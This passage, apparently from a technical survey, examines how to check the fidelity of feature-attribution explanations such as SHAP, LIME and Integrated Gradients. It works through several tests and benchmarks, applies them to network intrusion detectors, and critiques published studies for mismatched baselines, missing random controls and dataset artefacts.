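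If the method receives the true label, the features it ranks highest can predict the labels better than the full input does. This happened with many of the seven single-class methods tested on heart recordings, retinal images and hospital notes. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath prove that a method without access to the true label cannot leak it this way on average, so a tester should explain the predicted class. A single explanation can still exaggerate the probability of that class.

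### Which scores detect encoding

EVAL-X, from the 2021 paper by Jethani and colleagues, trains an evaluator on randomly masked records and then runs it on the features that each explanation selected. Because the masks are random, the evaluator cannot learn to infer the label from which features an explanation selects. An explanation that encodes a digit in its choice of a single pixel should therefore score badly. The score is the average log probability that the evaluator gives to the actual label, so it is never positive, and higher is better.

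Puli and colleagues add a penalty for encoding and call the result STRIPE-X:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information about the label in the choice of features, given their values)

They set α to 20. The table shows these scores and the ROAR results for the protocol example, assuming perfectly trained models and labels drawn from the detector's probabilities.

| Features named | Encodes? | ROAR accuracy (low is better) | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
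|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol and the property checked | No | 50% | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the property checked | Yes | 50% | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always the packet rate | No | 70% | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always the protocol | No | 70% | −0.69 | −0.69 |

ROAR gives the encoding explanation the best possible score, because removing the property that the detector checked leaves nothing that predicts the label. EVAL-X ranks it below the full explanation but above both single-feature explanations that don't encode, so a tester who allows only one feature would choose the encoding explanation. STRIPE-X ranks it last, well below the −0.69 score of a blind guess. Puli and colleagues treat any score below that of a blind guess as a sign of encoding.

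Accuracy alone can miss encoding. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) treats a 10% drop in accuracy on the EVAL-X evaluator as a sign of encoding. In the protocol example, the evaluator predicts an attack whenever the named property is high, and it is right 90% of the time. A model trained on the explanations does no better, so there is no drop.

Puli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated records with five inputs, one of which decided whether the first or second input mattered. EVAL-X scored an explanation that hid the deciding input at about −0.4 and one that always named the first input at about −0.6, while STRIPE-X ranked the two in the opposite order. They also tested REAL-X, a method that Jethani and colleagues designed to prevent encoding. When it could select only one input, its choices matched the encoding explanation on at least 80% of the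 records.

STRIPE-X needs an evaluator and a classifier that predicts which features the explanation will select. Errors in either model can make a non-encoding explanation appear to encode, and the large penalty magnifies those errors. Both models also learn from the data, so the tester has to train them on the detector's predictions to evaluate an explanation of the detector. Even then, a column the detector ignores can score well if it is a good substitute for one the detector uses. In the byte-count example, an explanation that always selects "octets" would get the same EVAL-X and STRIPE-X scores as one that always selects "bytes".

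## How can a fidelity test itself be checked?

The most direct way to check a fidelity test is to run it on a model whose correct explanation the tester knows. If the test scores wrong explanations above the correct one, there is little reason to trust its results on an unfamiliar detector.

A strict standard requires the correct explanation to get a perfect score, while a lenient one requires only that it score better than wrong explanations. The lenient standard is usually better because many scores have no fixed maximum. When zeros replace the feature values, the best possible comprehensiveness for one feature is 0.40 in the running example, but it might be 0.05 or 0.9 on another record. The weighted average that Tan and colleagues use fails even the lenient standard because it can score an exact attribution below one that credits only a single feature.

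### Coefficients of a linear model

Even a linear model, which seems to offer the clearest known answer, has at least three in the running example: its weights, its contributions measured from zero, and its contributions measured from the column averages. The weights and the contributions from zero rank the packet rate first, while the contributions from the averages rank the SYN-flag ratio first.

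The tester has to choose the reference before calling any attribution correct, and use the same reference for the replacement values. Otherwise the test can appear to fail only because the two references differ.

When the references match, a failure usually points to a coding error or to a formula that scores the wrong thing. A pass is weaker evidence, because features in a linear model contribute separately and the model applies the same formula to impossible records as to possible ones. A test could therefore pass on every linear model and still mislead on a random forest with correlated columns.

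### The path through a decision tree

A decision tree sends each record from its root to a leaf through yes/no splits, each on one feature, and the leaf determines the output. Changing features that are not on the record's path does not change the output, so the path shows which features the prediction depended on.

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, used such paths as known answers. They trained trees on two collections of 52,000 artificial images, keeping 2,000 from each for the tests. The images show circles, squares and crosses on a black background in one collection and on textured backgrounds in the other. The tree predicts a number calculated from how many of each shape there are. It treats each of the 16,384 pixels as a separate feature, so the setup resembles a very wide table.

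Each explanation listed the pixels on the path and weighted them by impurity, a measure of how mixed the training examples are at a split. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues considered these explanations perfectly faithful and scored them with four measures from Quantus. One was region perturbation, which removes parts of the input in order of importance and averages the drop in output.

| Measure | Score they expected | Black background | Textured background |
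|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

No measure gave the expected score, and three of the four did much worse on textured backgrounds, where removing pixels creates stranger images. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that the measures are too unreliable for real use. But at least one of their infidelity figures must be wrong, because values with a minimum of 3, a maximum of 48 billion and an average of 86 million can have a standard deviation of at most about 2 billion, and they report 11 billion.

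Shanklin and colleagues reject this verdict because measures that define fidelity differently can legitimately disagree. They don't explain why supposedly perfect explanations scored so badly on individual measures. A likely reason is that the explanations were not perfect in the sense the measures require.

For example, suppose a small tree returns 0.1 for flows with a low SYN-flag ratio, 0.9 for flows with a high ratio and a high packet rate, and 0.8 for flows with a high ratio and a low packet rate. Half of the training flows have a high ratio, and half of those have a high packet rate. For a flow with both features high, lowering the ratio reduces the output by 0.8, and lowering the packet rate reduces it by 0.1. If impurity is variance, the ratio split reduces it by 0.141 and the packet-rate split by 0.001. Because these weights describe how useful each split was across the training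 data, they do not predict the two drops, and infidelity is above zero even though both features are on the path.

The expected score of 1 for region perturbation is also doubtful. The measure is an average drop in the model's output, so its maximum depends on how far the output can fall. In the running example, with zeros as replacement values, the best ranking gives an average drop of 0.573. On the black backgrounds, a path can also include a pixel that is already black, and a test that removes pixels by painting them black shows no effect for that pixel.

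The study also does not compare its explanations with wrong ones, so the published averages cannot show whether a faithfulness correlation of 0.79 is good. It would be quite a good result if shuffled versions of the same weights scored near zero, but the measure would be nearly useless if they scored 0.75.

Faithfulness correlation dropped from 0.79 to 0.30 on textured images, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues built both sets of explanations in the same way from fully readable models, so the lower score does not mean that the explanations for textured images missed more of what the tree used. A tester should therefore not conclude from raw scores on different datasets that one model has better explanations.

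They also point out a problem with catch-all classes, which cover everything that fits no other class. Altering a record from such a class tends to produce another record of the same class, so the output barely changes regardless of which features the explanation ranks highest. The "benign" class of an intrusion detector can behave this way, as the benign class did in the Android malware detector that Warnecke and colleagues studied.

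### Data built from a known rule

A tester can also generate data from a rule, train a model on the data and treat the features in the rule as the correct explanation. This works only if the model has learned the rule, because a model can predict well from other features that carry the same information. A detector trained on flows labelled by their byte count may use the "octets" column instead.

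*Evaluation of post-hoc XAI approaches through synthetic tabular data* (Tritscher, Ring and colleagues, 2020) introduces a set of synthetic tables, hosted by the University of Würzburg, that nearly remove this problem. Each table has 12 yes/no columns and 4,096 records, one for every possible combination, and marks the relevant columns for each record. In one table, the label is 1 when exactly one of the first two columns is 1. A model that classifies all 4,096 records correctly must match the rule on every possible input. Changing a 0 to a 1 also never creates an impossible record.

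These tables can expose a bad choice of replacement value. Suppose a record has 0 in the first column and 1 in the second. A test that removes features by setting them to 0 leaves the first column unchanged and finds no effect, although changing that column to 1 would reverse the label. Passing on this table shows that a test can handle one kind of interaction, but not that it can handle correlated columns or continuous values. *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods* takes a similar approach. It uses equations to define the correct explanations for three datasets and evaluates LIME on them.

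*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) used three tasks with continuous features, each with 5,000 records, 20 features and three classes. In the linear task, each class's score was a weighted sum of the first five features, and the other 15 features were noise. The sparse nonlinear task used sines, squares and products of five features, and the interaction task relied mainly on products of six. Each record's label was the class with the highest score after adding some random noise to the scores.

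Katakam trained a neural network on each task and compared the attributions from five explanation methods with the generating rule. One of them, Katakam's own AGOP-IxG, finds the directions in which the network's gradients are consistently large across the training data and uses them to filter the gradient for the record being explained. It then multiplies the filtered gradient by each feature's distance from its mean. In the table, the first number is the average rank correlation with the correct attributions, and the second is the share of attribution given to irrelevant features.

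| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707; 0.066 | 0.516; 0.244 | 0.534; 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.642; 0.160 | 0.511; 0.409 | 0.466; 0.496 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559; 0.245 | 0.403; 0.453 | 0.432; 0.526 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.521; 0.299 | 0.400; 0.461 | 0.431; 0.536 |
| LIME | 0.696; 0.172 | 0.358; 0.619 | 0.230; 0.629 |

AGOP-IxG scores best throughout, but the scores measure agreement with the rule behind the data. The networks for the two nonlinear tasks reproduced every training label, including those the added noise had changed, so they must have learned something that is not in the rule, possibly from the irrelevant features. If so, a faithful explanation would give those features some credit, and this benchmark would penalise it. AGOP-IxG may score well partly because its filter removes such quirks of the network.

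Katakam left out misclassified test records because the network may have used different features to reach a wrong answer. That avoids the clearest mismatches, but the same network made the correct predictions and may have used different features for those too.

The benchmark's definition of a correct attribution also affects which methods score well. For the two nonlinear tasks, Katakam multiplies each feature's value by the gradient of the true score. One class in the sparse task has the score x₂x₃ + x₄. If the three values are 1, 1 and 0.8, the benchmark treats attributions of 1, 1 and 0.8 as correct. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero would split the product between x₂ and x₃ and give 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, which ranks x₄ first. SHAP would do the same if the features are independent and average zero. Both methods would lose points even if the model had learned the score perfectly.

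In the linear task, the correct attribution uses only the winning class's weights, so the benchmark would count a feature as important even if it raised all three class scores equally. Such a feature never affects which class wins, and a network trained on the labels does not need it.

The rank correlations also understate how well the methods rank the features. The 15 irrelevant features in the linear task are tied because their correct attributions are all exactly zero. A method that gives them slightly different values cannot score above about 0.76, even if it ranks everything else perfectly. AGOP-IxG's score of 0.707 is close to that limit.

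To check a fidelity test with this benchmark, a tester would run it on the same explanations and see whether it ranks the five methods in the same order as the benchmark does. Katakam ran ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, but only on two real datasets with no known answers. Average accuracy after removal was between 78.8% and 80.1% for all five methods on Adult Income, and between 74.9% and 76.7% on a credit-card dataset. AGOP-IxG came last on Adult Income and third on the credit-card dataset. Katakam attributes the difference from the synthetic results to ROAR's use of a single ranking for the whole dataset. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot show whether ROAR would have found the best method on the synthetic tasks.

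### Anomalies with marked causes

Experts or dataset builders can sometimes mark which features make a record abnormal. Tritscher, Krause and Hotho (2023), in *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection*, compared explanations with such marks for two kinds of data: business records containing fraud and photographs of defective products. Their ROC score is the percentage chance that a marked feature gets a higher attribution than an unmarked one. They ran SHAP on the business records with four kinds of replacement value.

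| Replacement value in SHAP | ROC score |
|---|---|
| Mean of the training data | 74.4 |
| Zeros | 82.1 |
| Nearest normal training record | 56.0 |
| Values optimised to look normal to the detector | 88.6 |

Changing only the replacement value moved SHAP from near chance to the best result in the table. The four choices ranked in the same order on a second measure, cosine similarity. The nearest normal record did badly even though it was real. Tritscher, Krause and Hotho explain that mixing its values with those of the anomaly can create new anomalies. The optimised values also have a weakness, because on the photographs the optimisation found changes too small to see that made the detector treat a defective product as normal.

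Their random controls also need checking. On the business records, attributions made of pure noise scored 22.7, and noise multiplied by the record's values scored 52.3. A truly random ranking should average 50, so something in the procedure pushed the pure-noise attributions towards irrelevant features. Whether an explanation scoring 45 does better than random therefore depends on which control is used.

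In *Evaluating feature relevance XAI in network intrusion detection* (2023), Tritscher, Wolf and colleagues at the University of Würzburg applied SHAP to several kinds of intrusion detector and evaluated detection and explanation quality together. SHAP could produce high-quality explanations, but only with carefully chosen replacement data. Default settings and common choices that worked for one detector did not transfer to others. A tester therefore has to validate SHAP's settings on each detector.

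It makes sense to evaluate both kinds of quality together, because the marked features describe the attack and the detector may have raised the alert for another reason. Low agreement between an explanation and the marked features can mean that the explanation is poor or that the detector relies on the wrong evidence. High agreement is more informative, since a method is unlikely to find the marked features repeatedly by accident. But a method that favours unusual values could also find them without describing the detector.

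When nobody has marked the causes, a tester can alter some features of real traffic and check whether the explanation ranks them highly. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did this with changes designed to fool a detector. The protocol-aware version of LIME located the changes better than standard LIME, giving the altered features an average rank of 41.2 rather than 73.0. However, the detector does not necessarily rely on the features that were altered.

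### Checks that need no known answer

Nobody knows the correct explanation for most trained detectors, but a tester can still check whether a fidelity test gives consistent results. According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues proposed three such checks in *Sanity checks for saliency metrics* (2020), applied them to region perturbation and the faithfulness estimate, and judged both unreliable for image explanations.

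One check is consistency across records. The tester ranks several explanation methods on each record and measures how similar the rankings are. If a deletion test ranks SHAP above LIME on 95 of 100 varied flows, it will probably do so on similar new flows. If it ranks SHAP higher on only 52, the overall winner may depend on which flows the tester chose.

A test can give consistent results and still be biased, as the faithfulness estimate was towards Feature Ablation in the benchmark by Pereira and colleagues. Results can also vary because the fidelity of the explanations really does vary. LIME, for example, may describe a model well on some records and badly on records near a threshold.

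Another check is to compare measures that should capture the same property. If they agree, a programming error in one of them is less likely, but both can still be wrong if they use the same unsuitable replacement value. Disagreement is a warning only between measures of the same property, because scores for different properties can conflict even when calculated correctly.

*The meta-evaluation problem in explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) examined how a measure's scores change under disturbance. A good measure's scores should barely change under slight noise but change clearly under severe disruption. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report that Pixel Flipping, a deletion test that removes single pixels, did best of the ten fidelity measures in that study but was not perfect.

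A tester with tabular data can apply the same idea by damaging an explanation on purpose. In the running example, with zeros as replacement values, reversing the Integrated Gradients ranking raises the deletion area (lower is better) from 0.385 to 0.665, so the test detects the damage. But swapping the top two features of the SHAP ranking improves its area from 0.428 to 0.385, because the swap happens to produce the order that replacement with zeros favours. Small changes are therefore a fair check only if the original explanation already scores best on the test. Passing this check shows that the test can detect the kinds of damage the tester tried.

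A fidelity test should also separate real explanations from random ones. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* includes this control in a study of Rashomon sets, which are groups of models with nearly equal accuracy. Metamorphic testing is a way to test software when the correct output is unknown, by checking relations that should hold between several outputs.

The study trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the lowest, which left 16 for California Housing and 27 for Wine Quality. It then shifted each feature by the same amount in 50 test records and compared the responses with SHAP and LIME attributions. The first row of the table gives rank correlations, for which higher is better. The other rows give the percentage of cases that broke the expected relation.

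| Expected relation | Housing: SHAP | Housing: LIME | Wine: SHAP | Wine: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions and responses have the same order | 0.626 | 0.711 | 0.290 | 0.313 |
| The top feature has more effect than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Models with the same top feature respond to it in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Models with different top features each respond more to their own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
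| Features with almost no attribution have almost no effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The top two attributions and responses are in the same proportion | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Random attributions had a rank correlation of about 0. Over 50 independent records, the average correlation for random rankings of the wine features would have a standard error of about 0.045, so SHAP's 0.290 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The attributions therefore contain information about how the models respond to shifts, but this does not mean that they are 29% faithful, or that explanations of the wine models are less than half as good as those of the housing models.

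Even an exact SHAP attribution can get a middling score (its rank correlation would be 0.5 in the running example), because shifting each feature by the same amount measures the model's weights, which SHAP does not. This difference may also explain part of LIME's small lead, since LIME's coefficients are often closer to the slopes that a small shift measures. The study treats a broken relation as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the explainer has failed.

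Some of the relations are also easier to satisfy than others. Two models that have learned almost the same function respond in the same direction to nearly any feature, so a low failure rate in the third row is weak evidence about the explanations. The fourth row has high failure rates, but SHAP's top features differed in only 10% to 12% of the model pairs, and LIME's in 3% or fewer.

LIME gave the same top feature for almost every pair of the 27 wine models. One feature may dominate all the models, or LIME may miss differences between them. A tester could find out by shifting each feature in every model and checking whether the same one always has the largest effect.

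## What have fidelity tests found on network-traffic models?

Several studies of intrusion detectors measure fidelity with a test called descriptive accuracy. Warnecke and colleagues defined it for the four security systems on which they also studied coverage completeness. Those systems detect malware and flaws in source code, not network attacks. Descriptive accuracy is a deletion test with zeros as replacement values:

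DAₖ(x) = score of class c after setting the k highest-ranked features of x to 0

Here c is the class the model predicted for the unaltered sample. For each k, Warnecke and colleagues averaged this score over the samples, then calculated the area under the resulting curve, so a smaller area is better.

| System | Integrated Gradients | LRP | LIME | Gradients | LEMNA | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
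| Drebin+ | 0.446 | 0.474 | 0.580 | 0.472 | 0.656 | 0.891 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.206 | 0.213 | 0.257 | 0.213 | 0.405 | 0.565 |
| DAMD | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.919 | 0.858 | 0.983 | 0.966 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.574 | 0.625 | 0.571 | 0.856 | 0.764 | 0.869 |

LEMNA is a black-box method designed for security models. It resembles LIME but fits a mixture of linear models instead of a single one. Integrated Gradients has the smallest area on three systems and is a close second to LIME on VulDeePecker.

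Zero is a sensible replacement value for Drebin+ and Mimicus+, because their features are yes/no and a zero means the app or document lacks the feature. For DAMD, which reads bytecode, Warnecke and colleagues replaced instructions with an instruction that does nothing. For VulDeePecker, they replaced pieces of source code with vectors of zeros.

SHAP's poor results may come more from how Warnecke and colleagues ran it than from the method itself. It returned all zeros for at least one benign app, which gives a deletion test no order for removing features. Integrated Gradients may also have had an advantage if they used a vector of zeros as its baseline, which they mention as an option, because the explainer and the test would then have shared a reference. They report no random-ranking control, so it is unclear whether SHAP's 0.565 on Mimicus+ is better than a random ranking would score. The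 four systems date from 2017 and 2018, so the table is now mainly of historical interest.

### Leaving features out of training

Arreche and Abdallah applied a modified version of descriptive accuracy to network traffic. They add up each feature's attributions over many records to get one ranking for the whole dataset. They then drop the top 5, 10, 25, 50 or 70 features, if the dataset has that many, train a new neural network on the rest and measure its accuracy. This is close to ROAR, except that every record loses the same features.

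Dropping whole columns requires no replacement values and creates no impossible records, but like ROAR, it tests a new model instead of the one that the method explained. The feature ranking can also be wrong before the test begins, because Arreche and Abdallah add signed attributions for Integrated Gradients and LRP. A feature with +0.4 on half of the records and −0.4 on the other half gets a total of zero.

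On RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021, accuracy fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 when columns were removed according to the rankings from Integrated Gradients and LRP. Always predicting the most common of the three classes would give an accuracy of at least one third. A well-trained network should do at least that well even if the remaining columns are useless, so part of the drop may be due to poor training.

On CICIDS-2017, removing the features that each method ranked most important lowered accuracy only from about 0.85 to 0.79 for Integrated Gradients and DeepLift. For LRP, accuracy stayed level or rose. Arreche and Abdallah still judge LRP the best of the three methods overall on this test.

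Accuracy stayed level under the LRP ranking but not under the other two, which counts against one of their explanations for the LRP result, that all the features contribute almost equally to the network. They also mention the "curse of dimensionality", by which they mean having far more features than classes. The term usually refers to having too few records for the number of features, but CICIDS-2017 has about 2.8 million records for 78 features.

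Their third suggestion, that hidden relationships among the features keep accuracy up, is more convincing. The dataset includes both the standard deviation and the variance of packet lengths, and two columns for the average packet size in the backward direction. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar surplus of columns. When they retrained classifiers on the 15% of inputs that their protocol-aware SHAP ranked highest, the median F1 score fell by only 0.68 percentage points.

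Redundancy can explain a level curve, but not why the curves for LRP and Integrated Gradients differed. In the published rankings for CICIDS-2017, the two methods have the same top five features in the same order, and the next five are almost identical. After five removals, both tests therefore train a network on the same columns, and any difference in accuracy at that point comes from chance in training. The rankings also vary between runs. Over three runs on this dataset, only 55% of the top 20 features stayed the same for Integrated Gradients and 65% for LRP. Repeated training would show how much of the gap between the curves is noise, but Arreche and Abdallah report no repeats for this test.

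### Sorting alerts at a university

Many organisations keep a rule-based detector and use machine learning to decide which of its alerts deserve attention. Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) studied such a model at Tallinn University of Technology in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*. Their data came from 60 days of alerts from Suricata, an open-source detector. Human analysts had labelled the alerts "important" or "irrelevant". The researchers took a balanced sample of 20,000 alert groups, trained an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. It classified 3,985 of the 4,000 test cases correctly.

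They explained 2,000 predictions with four methods and measured fidelity with faithfulness correlation and monotonicity. The university's analysts also chose five features, and the last column of the table gives the share of these that appear among the explanation's top features.

| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Explanations that pass monotonicity | Match with analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLift | 0.756 | 78% | 0.675 |
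| LIME | 0.421 | 60% | 0.525 |
| SHAP | 0.396 | 64% | 0.474 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.176 | 74% | 0.341 |

DeepLift scores best on all three measures. Its average correlation has a standard error of only 0.006, so sampling chance cannot explain the lead. The order of the other methods depends on the measure. Integrated Gradients, for example, has the worst correlation but the second-best monotonicity.

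The gap between DeepLift and Integrated Gradients is surprising, because Warnecke and colleagues considered the two so closely related that they tested only one of them. Different baselines could produce such a gap, but Kalakoti and colleagues give no numerical baseline for the explainers or the test. The baseline matters a lot for their data because many of the columns use −1 as a code for "not set" or "several ports", and min-max scaling turns the lowest value into 0. Replacing a value in such a column with zero would therefore insert that code instead of a low value.

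The match with the analysts' features measures plausibility, although Kalakoti and colleagues treat it as validation of the explanations. They also report the share of total attribution that falls on those five features. For DeepLift, this share averages 0.78 with a standard deviation of 25, which is impossible for a share between 0 and 1. Their formula divides by a sum in which positive and negative attributions can cancel, so the result can be very large when the sum is close to zero.

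### Detectors that the standard software could not test

*Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2024) covers more elaborate detectors, most of which learn what normal traffic looks like and flag deviations from it. Kumar and Thing tried three toolkits for measuring the quality of SHAP explanations, including Quantus and OpenXAI, but none supported these custom models. The obstacle was the toolkits' software, since a perturbation test needs only a way to run the model on altered records.

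TRUSTEE imitates a whole detector with one decision tree. Its fidelity could be measured as the R² between the tree's outputs and the detector's.

| Detector | Mirai botnet traffic | CICIDS-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.786 | 0.843 |
| ENIDrift | 0.715 | 0.929 |
| HELAD | 0 | 0 |
| HorusEye | −1.365 | −0.956 |

For HELAD and HorusEye, the tree does no better than a constant, so it is useless as an explanation. For Kitsune on the Mirai traffic, the tree with a fidelity of 0.786 has 66,689 leaves, too many for anyone to read. Pruning it to 19 leaves lowered the fidelity only to 0.721, a loss worth accepting for a tree that an analyst can read.

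### Comparing explanations with lists of expected features

At the University of Southampton, Alquliti, Karafili and Kang (2025), in *Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics*, compared explanations with security knowledge instead of model outputs. They used two public catalogues of attack and defence techniques, MITRE ATT&CK and D3FEND, to list the features that should matter for each type of attack. They then explained three detectors trained on a balanced part of CICIDS-2017 with SHAP and calculated

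precision = expected features among the top k / k

recall = expected features among the top k / all expected features

| Detector | Precision, top 5 | Recall, top 5 | Precision, top 40 | Recall, top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| CNN-BiLSTM | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Random forest | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.63 |

The CNN-BiLSTM network combines two ways of finding patterns in sequences. Alquliti and colleagues did not run the model on records with altered features, so their scores do not measure fidelity. They also used only one explanation method, so they cannot show which method is best.

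Denial of service has ten expected features, so five columns drawn at random from the 78 would have a precision of 0.13 on average. The random forest's overall score of 0.09 looks no better than this chance level, though the level differs between attacks. A low score could mean that SHAP described the forest badly, that the forest relied on unexpected features, or that the list of expected features was incomplete. The lists for botnet and infiltration attacks were empty, so every explanation of those attacks had a recall of zero.

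### Why the studies name different winners

The table compares the five studies that might help an analyst choose an explanation method. For El-Mahmoud and colleagues, it shows results for the standard versions of the methods on the neural network.

| Study | Data | Change to the features | Score | Order of the methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues | Apps, PDF documents and source code | Zero or a neutral value | Area under the class-score curve | Integrated Gradients, LRP, LIME, gradients, LEMNA, SHAP |
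| Arreche and Abdallah | Three traffic datasets | Columns dropped, network retrained | Accuracy | LRP, Integrated Gradients, DeepLift (their overall verdict) |
| Kalakoti and colleagues | Suricata alerts | Baseline not given | Faithfulness correlation | DeepLift, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients |
| El-Mahmoud and colleagues | Four traffic datasets | Column mean | Correlation with the drop in score | SHAP, Integrated Gradients, DeepLift, LIME |
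| Alquliti and colleagues | CICIDS-2017 | None | Match with expected features | Only SHAP tested |

Four studies compare explanation methods, and each ranks a different one first. SHAP comes first in one study and last in another. These rankings cannot be averaged, because the studies differ in almost everything that affects a fidelity score. Two of them correlate attributions with changes in the output, and two measure how far performance or a class score falls. Replacing feature values with zeros instead of column means, or testing a retrained network instead of the original, can change the order. Even within the study by El-Mahmoud and colleagues, the order changed and several correlations changed sign when the explainers used different altered records.

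Studies also sometimes use the same method name for different calculations. Arreche and Abdallah use the name DeepLift for DeepExplainer, a tool from the SHAP software that builds on DeepLift. Kalakoti and colleagues ran the same tool but called it SHAP, and used another library for DeepLift. In their test, DeepExplainer scored 0.396 and DeepLift scored 0.756. Combining the studies by method name would therefore credit DeepExplainer's results to two methods.

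The studies also make it hard to judge how good the best-scoring method is. Zero is a natural baseline for the two correlation scores, but the deletion and retraining tests need a random ranking as a control. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), which uses ordinary tabular data, includes one. Removing the five features that SHAP ranked highest changed the predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 for five random features. SHAP's ranking also beat all 20 random orders for every combination of model and random seed.

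An analyst choosing an explanation method for a particular detector would therefore learn more from a small test on that detector than from any of these rankings. The test should use one set of replacement values that suits the analyst's question and include random feature rankings as a baseline.

### When the dataset rewards the wrong features

A faithful explanation can look wrong because the detector has learned something irrelevant. Many public datasets come from staged attacks in a small network, and the staging can leave traces that separate attacks from normal traffic. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) calls signs of such flaws in synthetic datasets for network intrusion detection systems (NIDS) "bad design smells". *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) examines errors in CICIDS-2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018.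 Most of the network studies above used at least one of those datasets.

Suppose the attacking machine in a staged recording always announces a TCP window of 1,024 bytes, and no other machine does. (The window is the amount of data that a machine is ready to receive.) A detector that checks only the window size will classify every recorded flow correctly, and testing will not reveal the problem because the test data contain the same pattern. The correct explanation of this detector ranks the window size first. It passes a fidelity test because replacing that value with a normal one removes the alert. An explanation that names the packet rate would look better to an expert but would fail the test.

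A test that retrains the model could miss the problem, because a new detector may do just as well with the packet rate.

Arreche and Abdallah's rankings for RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 suggest that this may have happened with a real dataset. Integrated Gradients and LRP both rank the total number of exported flows first and the time of the flow's last packet second. The time of the first packet is fifth, and a flow identifier is also in the top ten. Both times count from when the monitoring device started, so if the attacks took place in particular periods, the model could recognise them by when they occurred. DeepLift ranks three TCP window columns highest, which seem more relevant to an attack, but the large falls in accuracy occurred with the Integrated Gradients and LRP rankings.

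Those rankings may therefore faithfully describe a detector that would fail on another day's traffic. A tester could check this by training the detector without the clock and identifier features, or by testing it on traffic from a different period.

Warnecke and colleagues found that features unrelated to security strongly influenced the predictions of all four of their systems. They recommend using explanations to find and remove such artefacts, which works only if the explanations are faithful. The artefacts are also a good reason not to choose an explanation method by how well it matches expert expectations. Tritscher and colleagues evaluate detection and explanation together, which helps to distinguish a model's reliance on artefacts from an unfaithful explanation, provided that the detection test uses data without the same artefacts.

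### Does agreement between methods help?

Explanation methods often disagree on network data, so analysts who look for agreement between two methods before trusting an explanation often won't find it. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared 66 pairs of configurations on each of four datasets, and the average rank correlation was between 0.26 and 0.31. LIME and SHAP had a correlation of −0.14 when they explained the same neural network on NSL-KDD.

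Correlated features are one likely cause of disagreement between explanation methods, since two methods can name different columns that carry the same information. *I Choose You* (Dietz, Schleicher and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing surplus features before training would make SHAP and LIME agree more. The study tried six ways of selecting ten features and used two scores to measure agreement on the top five. One score counts the features that appear in both lists with the same sign. The other counts matches from the top of the list until the first mismatch.

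On synthetic data, selection helped in predictable ways. Grouping correlated columns and keeping one from each group worked best when the extra columns were exact copies. When they were noise, this method sometimes kept the noise, and agreement fell.

The results on real traffic were much weaker. Dietz and colleagues tested a random forest and a small neural network on CICIDS-2017, CIDDS-001 and Edge-IIoTset, and explained 300 records for each combination. On CICIDS-2017, agreement between SHAP and LIME usually rose only slightly, even though feature selection cut about 70 features to ten. The selection method that raised agreement most for the neural network also lowered its F1 score by roughly 5%. On Edge-IIoTset, SHAP and LIME already agreed well, and feature selection sometimes made them agree less.

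Even the small gains may overstate the benefit, because top-five lists agree more by chance when there are fewer features to choose from. Two random top-five lists share 7% of their entries on average when drawn from 70 features, and 50% when drawn from ten. If the signs are also random and must match, the averages fall to about 4% and 25%. A modest rise in agreement after cutting 70 features to ten could be due entirely to chance.

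Feature selection also changes the model, so any new agreement concerns explanations of a different detector. In one of the synthetic experiments, choosing features at random gave the highest ordered agreement, but accuracy fell sharply. Dietz and colleagues suspect that the random choice often left one useful feature among weak ones, so both methods easily ranked it first.

How well two explanations agree does not establish how faithful they are. In the running example, the Integrated Gradients and SHAP attributions are both exact but disagree about the top feature. Kumar and Thing found the opposite case when they measured how many of the features on a path through the TRUSTEE tree were also among SHAP's top features. On the Mirai traffic, HorusEye had the highest agreement, at 0.38, but its tree was the least faithful of the four, with outputs further from the detector's than a constant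 would have been.
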